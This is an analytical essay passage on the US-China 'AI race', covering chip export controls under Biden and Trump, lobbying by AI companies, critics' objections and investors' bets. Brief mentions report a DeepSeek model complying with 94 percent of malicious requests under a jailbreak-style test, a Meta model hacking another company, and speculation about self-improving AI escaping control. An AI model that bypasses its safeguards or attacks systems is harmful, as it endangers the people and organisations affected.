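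The NSC's technology staff settled on this approach in a strategy paper that senior officials approved in the summer of 2021. A plan for the first controls was ready by the end of that year, but the administration argued about it for months. The Treasury was the most vocal opponent. Its officials thought China would catch up whatever the United States did, and that a China dependent on American technology would be easier to negotiate with. They also thought that China would learn to make its own chips if the United States cut off the supply. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy sided with the NSC, and the Pentagon was worried that China's military was catching up.

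Biden sided with the NSC because he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. China's angry reaction to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan that August determined the timing. One official told Carnegie that the reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger".

AGI played a smaller and less certain part. Carnegie writes that Biden officials considered restrictions essential for winning "the race to artificial general intelligence". Most of the surrounding account cites interviews, but the footnote for this sentence instead names a White House summary of a meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping, and links to a consultancy's explainer on AGI. There is better evidence that officials at least considered that AGI might arrive. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* describes a 2022 planning exercise organized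 by Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Officials considered how an AI arms race with China might develop, with possible outcomes ranging from trade wars to real wars and the arrival of AGI.

Carnegie conducted the interviews in 2025, when talk of AGI was widespread in Washington, so officials may have remembered their 2021 reasoning as more farsighted than it was. They also had a reason to defend the policy, because Trump was by then reversing parts of it.

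The controls did introduce one goal that fits a winner-take-all belief well. Under Biden, the United States began trying to make its chip lead over China as large as possible, whereas it had previously tried to stay a fixed number of generations ahead. Officials explained the change partly on technical grounds. Enough older chips working together can supply the same computing power as a smaller number of new ones, so they expected a fixed lead in chip quality to soon stop mattering. But Carnegie also describes a broader theory behind the policy, in which American superiority in computing "would compound over time".

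### AGI appears in the documents

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month after the controls. According to Transformer, senior Biden officials then became more concerned about AGI, and three ideas from the forums became popular among people working on AI policy: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The clearest official statement came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues quote it. Unlike the 2021 commission, this one named AGI as the goal. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also suggests a contest with a finish line, though it doesn't quite imply that the loser could never recover.

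The Biden administration issued its most ambitious chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025, days before leaving office. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the rule as an answer to how widely the United States should share its AI technology. A former official told Carnegie's historians that the aim was "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". The rule sorted countries into tiers, made it harder for companies to plan large computing clusters in second-tier countries, and gave them a reason to build data centers in the United States instead. It was also the first American rule to restrict exports of the weights of the most capable closed models.

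In his farewell address that same week, Biden still publicly described the goal as leadership. He warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards, and said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

Officials were blunter in private. Two days before Trump's inauguration, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported on background conversations with what it called Biden's "high command". According to the column, the officials worried about misinformation and lost jobs, but "every move, every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us" in AI. It paraphrased them as saying "Nothing else matters". Sullivan told the columnists on the record that the next few years would decide whether America or China prevailed in the AI arms race, and whether AI led to catastrophe.

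This is good evidence that China dominated the officials' thinking, because they said so in private and had imposed costly controls to match, but it is weaker evidence that they expected a single winner. "They basically said" introduces a paraphrase of unnamed people, and "every move" must be an exaggeration. In November 2024 Biden had agreed with Xi that neither country would let AI control decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and Sullivan was urging Trump to work with Xi on a global framework for AI.

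The column also rejects the winner-take-all belief. It predicts that "there won't be one winner in this AI race" because other countries will soon match any advance through their own research or spying. Transformer quotes the passage about keeping China from getting there first as evidence for the race to AGI, but omits this one. Sullivan has since been unwilling to commit to one forecast. He set out eight scenarios in an article for *Foreign Affairs*, and in PBS's *Fmr National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* the interviewer asked him about one in which a country that fell behind could catch up fairly easily.

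### Trump redefines winning

Both parties kept using the language of a race after Trump took office. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". In June, the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described fear of a world dominated by communist China as a rare belief that Trump and Biden shared.

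The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. According to Scott's *Beyond the Space Race*, the plan had "Winning the Race" on its cover and listed more than 90 policy actions. But David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan measured success by market share, and Sacks said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A stack here means all the chips, software and models that an AI product needs.

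This change in the goal reversed the argument about chips, since each chip sold to China would now keep a Chinese developer on American hardware and take a sale from Huawei. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares a race for military supremacy to building nuclear weapons and a race for economic supremacy to securing oil. Biden's diffusion rule was meant to limit the spread of advanced chips, but Trump's officials used "diffusion" to describe their goal.

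The policy changed in stages. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold chips because of the new licensing requirement, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). In May the administration dropped Biden's diffusion rule. It then decided to let H20 sales resume, which angered many national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The government would take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Rendall and colleagues argue that later sales of the more powerful H200 don't fit a consistent policy of racing either.

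Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) shows how the two definitions of winning divided executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should remain controlled, but saw an opportunity to spread AI built on American technology.

The case for selling was older than the Trump administration and close to what the Treasury had argued, unsuccessfully, in 2021 and 2022. Sullivan had heard a version of it from the investor Marc Andreessen, who told him that a national security adviser should also care whether the world's AI applications ran "on American rails". Sullivan called this "a very fair point". The 2025 reversal was therefore largely a victory for the side that had lost the earlier argument, whose supporters now worked in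 the White House.

Since then, official language has moved back toward a single winner. In June 2026 Sacks, who had left the White House, said the United States led by six to nine months and warned that overregulation could erase that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A lead of months matters more in a race with a finish line than in a competition for customers. A month later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the race as changing from a commercial sprint into a matter of national security, with the American and Chinese governments both considering whether to block foreign access to their best AI. In September, as leading AI companies called for a slowdown, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

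No earlier president had stated the winner-take-all idea so plainly, though the slogan does not specify what the winner gets. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that the White House was talking to China at the same time and had begun to call the subject of those talks "superintelligence".

### Who brought the idea to Washington?

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), an unpublished paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, proposes several ways the race narrative reached policymakers. Lu set out much of the argument in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The paper compares what technology companies said in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings with the policies that followed, and adds reporting on officials' careers and their institutions' funders.

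The first route was the movement of people from think tanks and commissions into government. Jason Matheny directed Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) before he took a technology post in the Biden White House. Tarun Chhabra went from CSET to run the NSC's technology staff, and Chris McGuire joined that staff after directing research for Schmidt's commission. Carnegie's interviews indicate that many of Biden's technology advisers had developed their views on chips at places such as CSET before entering government.

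Another route is philanthropy. The foundation Open Philanthropy supported CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship. The fellowship placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lu writes, with suitable caution, that this network and its allies "appear to have shaped" the administration's thinking.

Companies also made the case directly. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Private contacts may have mattered more than testimony. Carnegie reports that the NSC consulted leading AI labs informally when it assessed the risks of selling chips to China.

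In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, traces the key idea to earlier proposals by researchers concerned about AI safety. They wanted to control access to compute to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. He argues that the concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. At the same time, Sullivan and others were becoming interested in "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and can get from only a few suppliers. The 2022 controls combined the two ideas.

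None of this shows what the government would have done without these people, because the method doesn't compare them with similar officials who lacked their connections. The same caution applies to Trump's advisers. Transformer points out that Krishnan came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and that other appointees had ties to Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, but Trump may have chosen them because he liked their views.

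*DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives some evidence against a long, organized campaign. The speaker recalls that many people who expected AGI used to avoid discussing it with officials in Washington because they feared speeding up the race. He thought that, as a result, many officials still didn't know AGI might be close, or didn't believe it. A few well-placed advisers could still have made a difference, but most of the officials who supported the controls probably had other reasons.

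In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story that the United States and China are already racing for a lasting lead in AI is a fiction, and that it is dangerous because believing it could start such a race. He still finds it plausible, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that AI could at some point let the leader "maintain and consolidate" its advantage indefinitely. Whether the story is a fiction depends on what China wants, which is a separate question from how Americans came to believe it.

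### Which decisions depended on the belief?

A decision is evidence that officials believe in a decisive advantage only if ordinary rivalry would probably not have led to it. By that standard, the belief explains fewer decisions than critics suggest. Triolo writes that officials act on the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and Graylin describes Washington's strategy similarly in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Both are critics describing what officials think, and they have written together, so their agreement adds little evidence.

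Rivalry is enough to explain why the United States restricted China's access to technology at all. The first Trump administration began a trade war with China, and restrictions on particular Chinese firms came before the broad controls on chips. In 2019, before either joined the Biden administration, Sullivan and Kurt Campbell wrote that the era of engagement with China had "come to an unceremonious close", according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties in Congress welcomed the 2022 controls and that Republicans wanted more. Presumably few of those legislators needed a theory of AGI to take that position.

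The same is true of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $52.7 billion for semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. Supporters presented it as a way to compete with China, and several Republicans voted for it. But the China argument was less powerful than people often assume. A senior Biden official told Carnegie that, apart from the CHIPS Act, "the argument about China competition didn't tend to move people that much", although Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

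The design of the chip controls is harder to explain by rivalry alone. If officials had wanted only to keep American weapons ahead, they could have restricted sales to China's military and kept a fixed lead in chip quality. They instead restricted chips with many civilian uses and tried to make the lead as large as possible, because they expected an advantage in computing to grow. The advisers from CSET and Schmidt's commission probably did influence this design. They knew which parts of the supply chain China could not easily replace, and researchers at both institutions argued that China would struggle to build chipmaking equipment itself. But expecting a lead to grow is only part of believing in a decisive advantage, since someone can expect that and still think China will recover in ten or twenty years.

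Biden's diffusion rule is the best candidate for a policy that depended on the stronger belief. It burdened American companies and countries that were not rivals in order to control where anyone could build the largest AI clusters. Governments accept such burdens for nuclear material, and accepting them for compute would make sense if the first country to train AGI could dominate the others. But much of the rule can be explained more simply by Chinese companies' ability to get around the earlier controls by using chips in third countries. The proposal for a Manhattan Project depended on AGI by definition, but it was only a recommendation from an advisory body.

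Trump's chip sales suggest that this belief did not guide his policy. An official who expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would not sell its main rival the means to build it for 15 percent of the revenue. He might do so if he thought AGI was far away, which was the reason Krishnan gave, or if he accepted the Treasury's old argument that dependence gives the United States leverage, which was the reason Sacks gave.

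## How do AI companies use the argument?

AI companies usually ask for something when they warn officials about a race with China. When Sam Altman warned in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", he asked for billions of dollars. Companies that sell to the military have asked for bigger defense budgets. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Transformer reports that in January 2025, Scale's Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

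A company that sincerely feared a Chinese victory would also ask for money and favorable rules, so asking for them doesn't make its warning false. More useful questions are whether the request follows from the warning and whether the company would have wanted the same thing anyway.

### OpenAI's requests

In March 2025, OpenAI submitted proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and a narrow, shrinking American lead. Transformer found that the submission mentioned China more than 30 times, including at least once in every policy proposal.

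Lehane used the rivalry to support requests that otherwise have little in common:

- State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. Lehane argued that China benefited, because states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He wanted Congress to exempt companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they joined a voluntary federal program.
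- Chinese developers would probably train on copyrighted work whatever the law said. Strict copyright rules would therefore handicap American labs and do little for writers and artists.
- Biden's diffusion rule should stay, but with more countries in its top tier and no caps on the computing power those countries could buy. Allies should also ban Huawei's chips.

The first two arguments would work in any industry, because a rule that binds only one competitor puts it at a disadvantage. A winner-take-all belief makes that disadvantage look far more serious, because if a country that falls behind can never recover, almost no rule is worth the risk.

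Lehane also made two claims about AI progress that have opposite implications for whether a lead would last. He wrote that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every year, which would let a follower match last year's best model at a tenth of the price. But he also thought each further step in intelligence is worth far more than the one before, which would favor whoever is ahead.

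### Anthropic's two futures

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has linked the race to national power for years. In 2023 he told the Senate that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* set out the "entente strategy", in which, by Transformer's summary, allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a superior AI-equipped military.

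Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways this contest could turn out. In one, the United States has tightened its controls, and in 2028 its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead still growing. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Washington can negotiate with Beijing from a position of strength.

In the other future, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, its hackers get into more of the world's infrastructure, and its cheap models and data centers spread through poorer countries.

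Anthropic asked for three things to bring about the American lead. It wanted the government to stop chip smuggling, Chinese labs' use of American chips in foreign data centers, and sales of chipmaking equipment that existing rules fail to prevent. It wanted action against distillation by Chinese labs, including a law making clear that such copying is illegal. And it wanted the administration to keep promoting exports of American AI.

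The paper's main reason for expecting a lasting lead is computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and this advantage should grow as AI does more of the research. Anthropic cautions that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but a self-reinforcing lead comes close to winner-take-all even without one.

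A lead of 12 to 24 months would be very large at the current pace of AI progress. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, a model 12 months ahead could handle tasks about 10 times as long, and one 24 months ahead about 100 times as long. Anthropic estimated that the American lead in May was "at least several months". Its forecast therefore depends on Chinese labs falling much further behind once they lose access to smuggled chips and American models.

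Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic argued that a comfortable lead would make AI safer. It reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common method for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

### Ding's seven objections

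About two weeks later, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, called the paper dogma and challenged seven of its assumptions in a ChinAI article, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

One complaint is that the deadline keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic later wrote about 2028. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away. The complaint is fair about the field but weaker about Amodei, because Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI to *have arrived* by 2028, which is compatible with his earlier dates. Even on an unfavorable reading, the forecast has slipped by about a year.

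Ding's objection about diffusion is more serious. Anthropic wrote that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He expects AI to spread slowly too, because organizations have to change how they work. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, for a while they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls look worse, because China would have time to build a chip industry that the United States could not cut off.

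This argument is more convincing for armies and factories than for hacking, which needs little new equipment. Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month with its Claude Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. An attacker who found such bugs could exploit them immediately. Ding answers that much of Firefox turned out to be well defended, and he doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

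In a comment on the post, a reader who admired Ding's book objected that Ding hardly considers AI improving itself. This is the biggest gap in his case, because electricity could not improve itself as AI might. METR later found that progress has sped up, which makes the gap harder to ignore.

Ding also doubts that China would make better use of AI than America if its models were nearly as good. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's military shares technology with civilian industry less efficiently than America's does. He also rejects the idea that the future of AI must be either democratic or authoritarian. The two countries' industries are connected. Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers a Chinese model, for example. If China kept pace in AI, repression would not necessarily spread to other countries, just as the internet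 did not bring democracy to China, Russia or Iran.

Ding's last three objections, which he put in footnotes, vary in strength. He partly concedes that the Chinese government might have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, because China's rules on reporting software flaws could require it. On distillation, he warns that broad restrictions could hurt American developers. He adds that Anthropic is a poor messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books, but the settlement isn't evidence of how much Chinese labs rely on distillation.

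Ding disputes Anthropic's claim that a close race is more dangerous by quoting the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which adding teams sometimes reduces the danger. But that result concerns the number of teams, not the distance between them, which Anthropic was writing about. Ding's better point is that tighter chip controls could damage cooperation with China, especially if a future agreement relies on chips that help verify how their owners use them.

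A month after the paper, Amodei restated its premise more strongly in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and deny them to adversaries.

### The case against rules at home

Companies were citing competition from China to resist regulation before AGI came into the discussion. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. His prepared notes included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

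In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of how risky their uses were, so it is hard to know how much the China argument mattered. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill for a different reason, fearing that rules written so early would miss the risks that turned out to matter.

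The campaign then moved to Washington, where the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. Just Security's roundup of the Action Plan submissions lists federal preemption of state laws among their common themes. Both OpenAI and Google wanted it. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

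Some of the same companies and investors also began spending on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched one called Leading the Future. It raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two, one to influence AI policy in California and another to support sympathetic candidates for state office. This spending shows how much the donors dislike state regulation, but it is poor evidence that they expect a single winner, because companies in most industries would rather not follow fifty sets of rules.

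In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the reasoning behind such campaigns, which is to win first and deal with the risks later. He argues that this reasoning depends on three claims, all of which he rejects: that speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that getting ahead adds more to a country's security than careless development takes away.

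Abiri argues against a lasting lead by comparing American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, the best American model's advantage shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in about a year. These figures are old, and the exam scores exaggerate how far China had caught up, because the gap between two models has to shrink as both approach full marks, even if one is still much better at harder tasks. In mid-2026 Anthropic and David Sacks still put the American lead at several months or more, though both had reasons to emphasize the competition.

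Abiri cites American drug approvals as evidence that rules need not be slow. After Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and made other reforms, its median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. This shows that a well-funded regulator is faster than a poorly funded one, but 9.9 months is still a long time in AI. He also cites China, where regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while they assessed its security. American companies often imply that China lets its developers do as they please, and this example shows that it does not. But six months is also about the size of the lead Sacks described.

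Abiri is more persuasive about security. If rivals can copy or steal a dangerous capability within months, rushing to build it mostly brings forward the day when everyone has it. He concedes that rushing might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits. People who expect an intelligence explosion think it would, and benchmark scores from 2025 can't prove them wrong. He replies that nobody could recall an AGI that had escaped human control, so safety checks before release would matter even more.

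### Two views of a short delay

Amodei's June essay shows that people who believe in a race do not always support deregulation. He wanted independent experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block models that failed.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposal covers only companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Under the proposal, Congress could override state laws only with federal rules at least as strict. Anthropic had already supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to disclose more about safety.

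Zuckerberg drew the opposite conclusion in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August. He wrote that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He argued that delaying American releases by a month could put the country's leadership in AI at risk. He proposed giving the government early access to unfinished models and opposed a fixed review period before every release.

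This disagreement is partly about the length of the lead. A month of testing would use up half of a two-month lead, but only 4 to 8 percent of one lasting 12 to 24 months. Anthropic can therefore present chip controls as a way to make time for safety rules, while Meta expects the lead to stay too short for that.

One weakness in Zuckerberg's argument is that if everyone copies everything within months, an American lab that fell behind could copy too, so losing a month would not be a disaster. His worry makes more sense alongside a later passage about AI that improves itself. Such a system might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity and become more powerful than everyone else's AI combined. To prevent that, he wants several labs to reach self-improvement at about the same time and devote most of their computing power to people's own goals. But keeping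 rivals close together is hard to reconcile with his wish to slow down foreign labs.

### Should America sell the chips?

Companies disagree most sharply about chips. Nvidia says that for the United States to win the AI race, "America's full-stack platform must remain the global standard", according to Tom's Hardware. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3 that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the country does best when the world builds its AI on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He has also argued that giving up the Chinese market pushes China toward self-sufficiency (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

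Nvidia and Anthropic both want the United States to win, but they favor nearly opposite policies on selling chips to China. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, Amodei called the decision a "mistake", according to The Star's *Nvidia’s Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (2026). Nvidia measures winning by market share, as Trump's officials did, while Anthropic measures it by who has the most capable models, so they can agree that America must win and still disagree about whether to sell the chips.

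| Company | Chips for China | Rules for American developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Keep the ban | Voluntary federal program that overrides some state laws |
| Anthropic (2026) | Tighten controls | Mandatory outside testing, with power to block releases |
| Meta (2026) | Keep controls | Early government access, but no fixed delay before release |
| Nvidia (2025–2026) | Allow more sales | Protect open models |

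Meta and Anthropic agree about chips but not about distillation. Anthropic calls Chinese labs' use of distillation industrial espionage. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and says that American open models cannot lead without it.

Nvidia and Anthropic have also argued about basic facts. Anthropic once described people smuggling chips in prosthetic baby bumps and alongside live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales", according to Fortune. But at the December hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. This supports Anthropic's claim that chips are getting past the controls, but it doesn't show that better enforcement would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

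### Sincerity and self-interest

Each company's position suits its business. The licensing requirement of April 2025 forced Nvidia to write down $5.5 billion, according to Dyos (2025). Anthropic sells no chips, and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Meta plans to resume releasing open models, which would benefit from freedom to distill. Zuckerberg published his essay arguing against delaying releases only days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). PPC Land notes that the essay never mentions advertising, which pays for Meta's computing power.

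Few companies gave these warnings before they stood to gain from them. Altman's 2017 pitch came years before ChatGPT, but OpenAI already needed money. In 2016, Zuckerberg was trying to win over the Chinese government, and by 2018 he was warning about Chinese competition. Amodei has been more consistent and has warned about adversaries since at least 2023, though Anthropic was already competing in the market by then.

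A position is more revealing when it could hurt the company that takes it. Amodei criticized the H200 sales even though Nvidia is one of Anthropic's investors. He also proposed rules that could stop Anthropic from releasing its own models, the same month the company filed draft papers to sell shares to the public. Those rules would burden its largest rivals equally, so Anthropic would be at less of a disadvantage. But they would exempt small companies, so they don't look like an attempt to keep newcomers out. It is harder to see what OpenAI gave up by asking for looser copyright rules and relief from state laws, or what Nvidia gave up by asking to sell more chips.

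Anthropic's views also match those of many Biden officials, but Ding points out that several of them now work at Anthropic, so their agreement is weak independent support. The Treasury officials who opposed the controls under Biden made much the same argument as Nvidia, and they had less to gain from it.

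## Why do investors bet on a single winner?

AI companies have also told investors that the race will have few winners. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI, according to documents obtained by TechCrunch and excerpted in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. In its pitch deck, Anthropic said it planned to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

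This gave investors a reason to commit early. If the field was about to close to newcomers, anyone who waited to see which company did best would miss the chance to buy in cheaply. But Anthropic wrote "companies", in the plural, so it may have meant that a few leaders would shut out newcomers while still competing with one another. That is a weaker claim than winner-take-all, and so far it has held up better.

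Anthropic was more cautious in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company warned it might have to cut prices and that many customers could leave with little or no notice. The change in tone doesn't prove a change of mind, because shareholders can sue a company that hides such risks, whereas a startup writes a pitch deck to attract money. In the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the filing also made a claim closer to the one from 2023, that the company would lose to its rivals unless it managed to automate AI research.

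Investors can back a company in a winner-take-all contest without expecting it to win. Suppose someone thinks Anthropic has a 10 percent chance of becoming worth $20 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. They would still value it at $2 trillion. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) gave that figure as the top of the range for its public offering. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that three American companies could go public that year at more than $1 trillion each. Their shareholders might expect all three to prosper, or they might expect a single winner worth so much that a chance of owning it justifies the price of each company's shares.

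### The Situational Awareness fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on the argument of *Situational Awareness* and gave it the same name. Fortune (2026) describes its strategy as buying shares in the chip, infrastructure and power companies that should benefit from AI, and betting against industries that might fall behind. The fund controlled over $1.5 billion in 2025 and reached $45 billion at its peak (Roytburg, 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*). It borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own.

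In July 2026, traders began to worry that spending on AI infrastructure was not producing clear returns, and some memory-chip shares fell 30 percent. Banks demanded more collateral, so Aschenbrenner had to sell shares, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders worked out what he owned and bet against it. He finally sold most of his publicly traded holdings to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10 percent below market value. The fund survived with about $10 billion, including its stake in Anthropic.

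The fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026). For both figures to be right, the fund's value must have grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year.

The fund's latest list of American-traded holdings totaled $1.58 billion at the end of September, down from $20.24 billion three months earlier, according to Beren (2026) in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*. The largest holding was $441 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI chips. About $1 billion of the rest was in call options, which give their owner the right to buy shares later at a set price. These options covered the power company Bloom Energy, the cloud company Nebius, the memory maker SanDisk and a fund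 of memory companies. The list is a poor measure of the fund's size because it counts options at the value of the underlying shares and omits cash and private companies. In November Aschenbrenner was considering trading with borrowed money again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

Most of these investments are bets on AI spending. They don't require a single winner, and they probably pay best when several labs compete by spending heavily. The stake in Anthropic is closer to a bet on which lab will come first. The July losses don't refute Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI, since an investor who borrows heavily can be right about the next ten years and still run out of money in a bad month.

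### How belief alone can raise spending

A simple model, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock, shows why expecting a single winner leads companies to spend so much. Suppose five identical firms compete for a prize of value V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one firm spends x and the other four spend Y between them, its expected profit is

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

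The firm should keep spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings. This happens when V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1, where V is the prize, x is the firm's spending and Y is its rivals' total spending. If all five firms spend the same amount, Y is 4x, and the solution is x = 4V/25. With a prize of $1,000, each firm spends $160 and together they spend $800, four fifths of the prize.

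Now suppose the firms will share 800 of the 1,000 equally whatever they do, and only the remaining 200 goes to the winner. Each firm then spends 32. But the firms might mistakenly believe that the winner gets the full 1,000, and spend accordingly.

| What the firms believe | What is true | Each firm spends | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all 1,000 | Winner takes all 1,000 | 160 | 40 |
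| Winner takes only 200 | Winner takes only 200 | 32 | 168 |
| Winner takes all 1,000 | Winner takes only 200 | 160 | 40 |

The last two rows describe the same market. The firms in the last row spend five times as much only because of their beliefs, and together they give up 640 in profit.

If four believers spent 160 each, a fifth firm that knew the truth would do best to spend nothing and collect its guaranteed 160, because its first dollar would add only about 31 cents to its expected winnings (200/640). In this example, a firm that sees its rivals spend heavily has good enough reason to join them only if it also thinks it would lose most of the market if a rival won.

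The model leaves out the most ordinary reason to invest, which is to create something customers want. It also only slightly supports a common claim among technology executives that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. When everything is at stake, a firm loses about 9 in expected profit if it spends 80 less than the best amount and about 7 if it spends 80 more.

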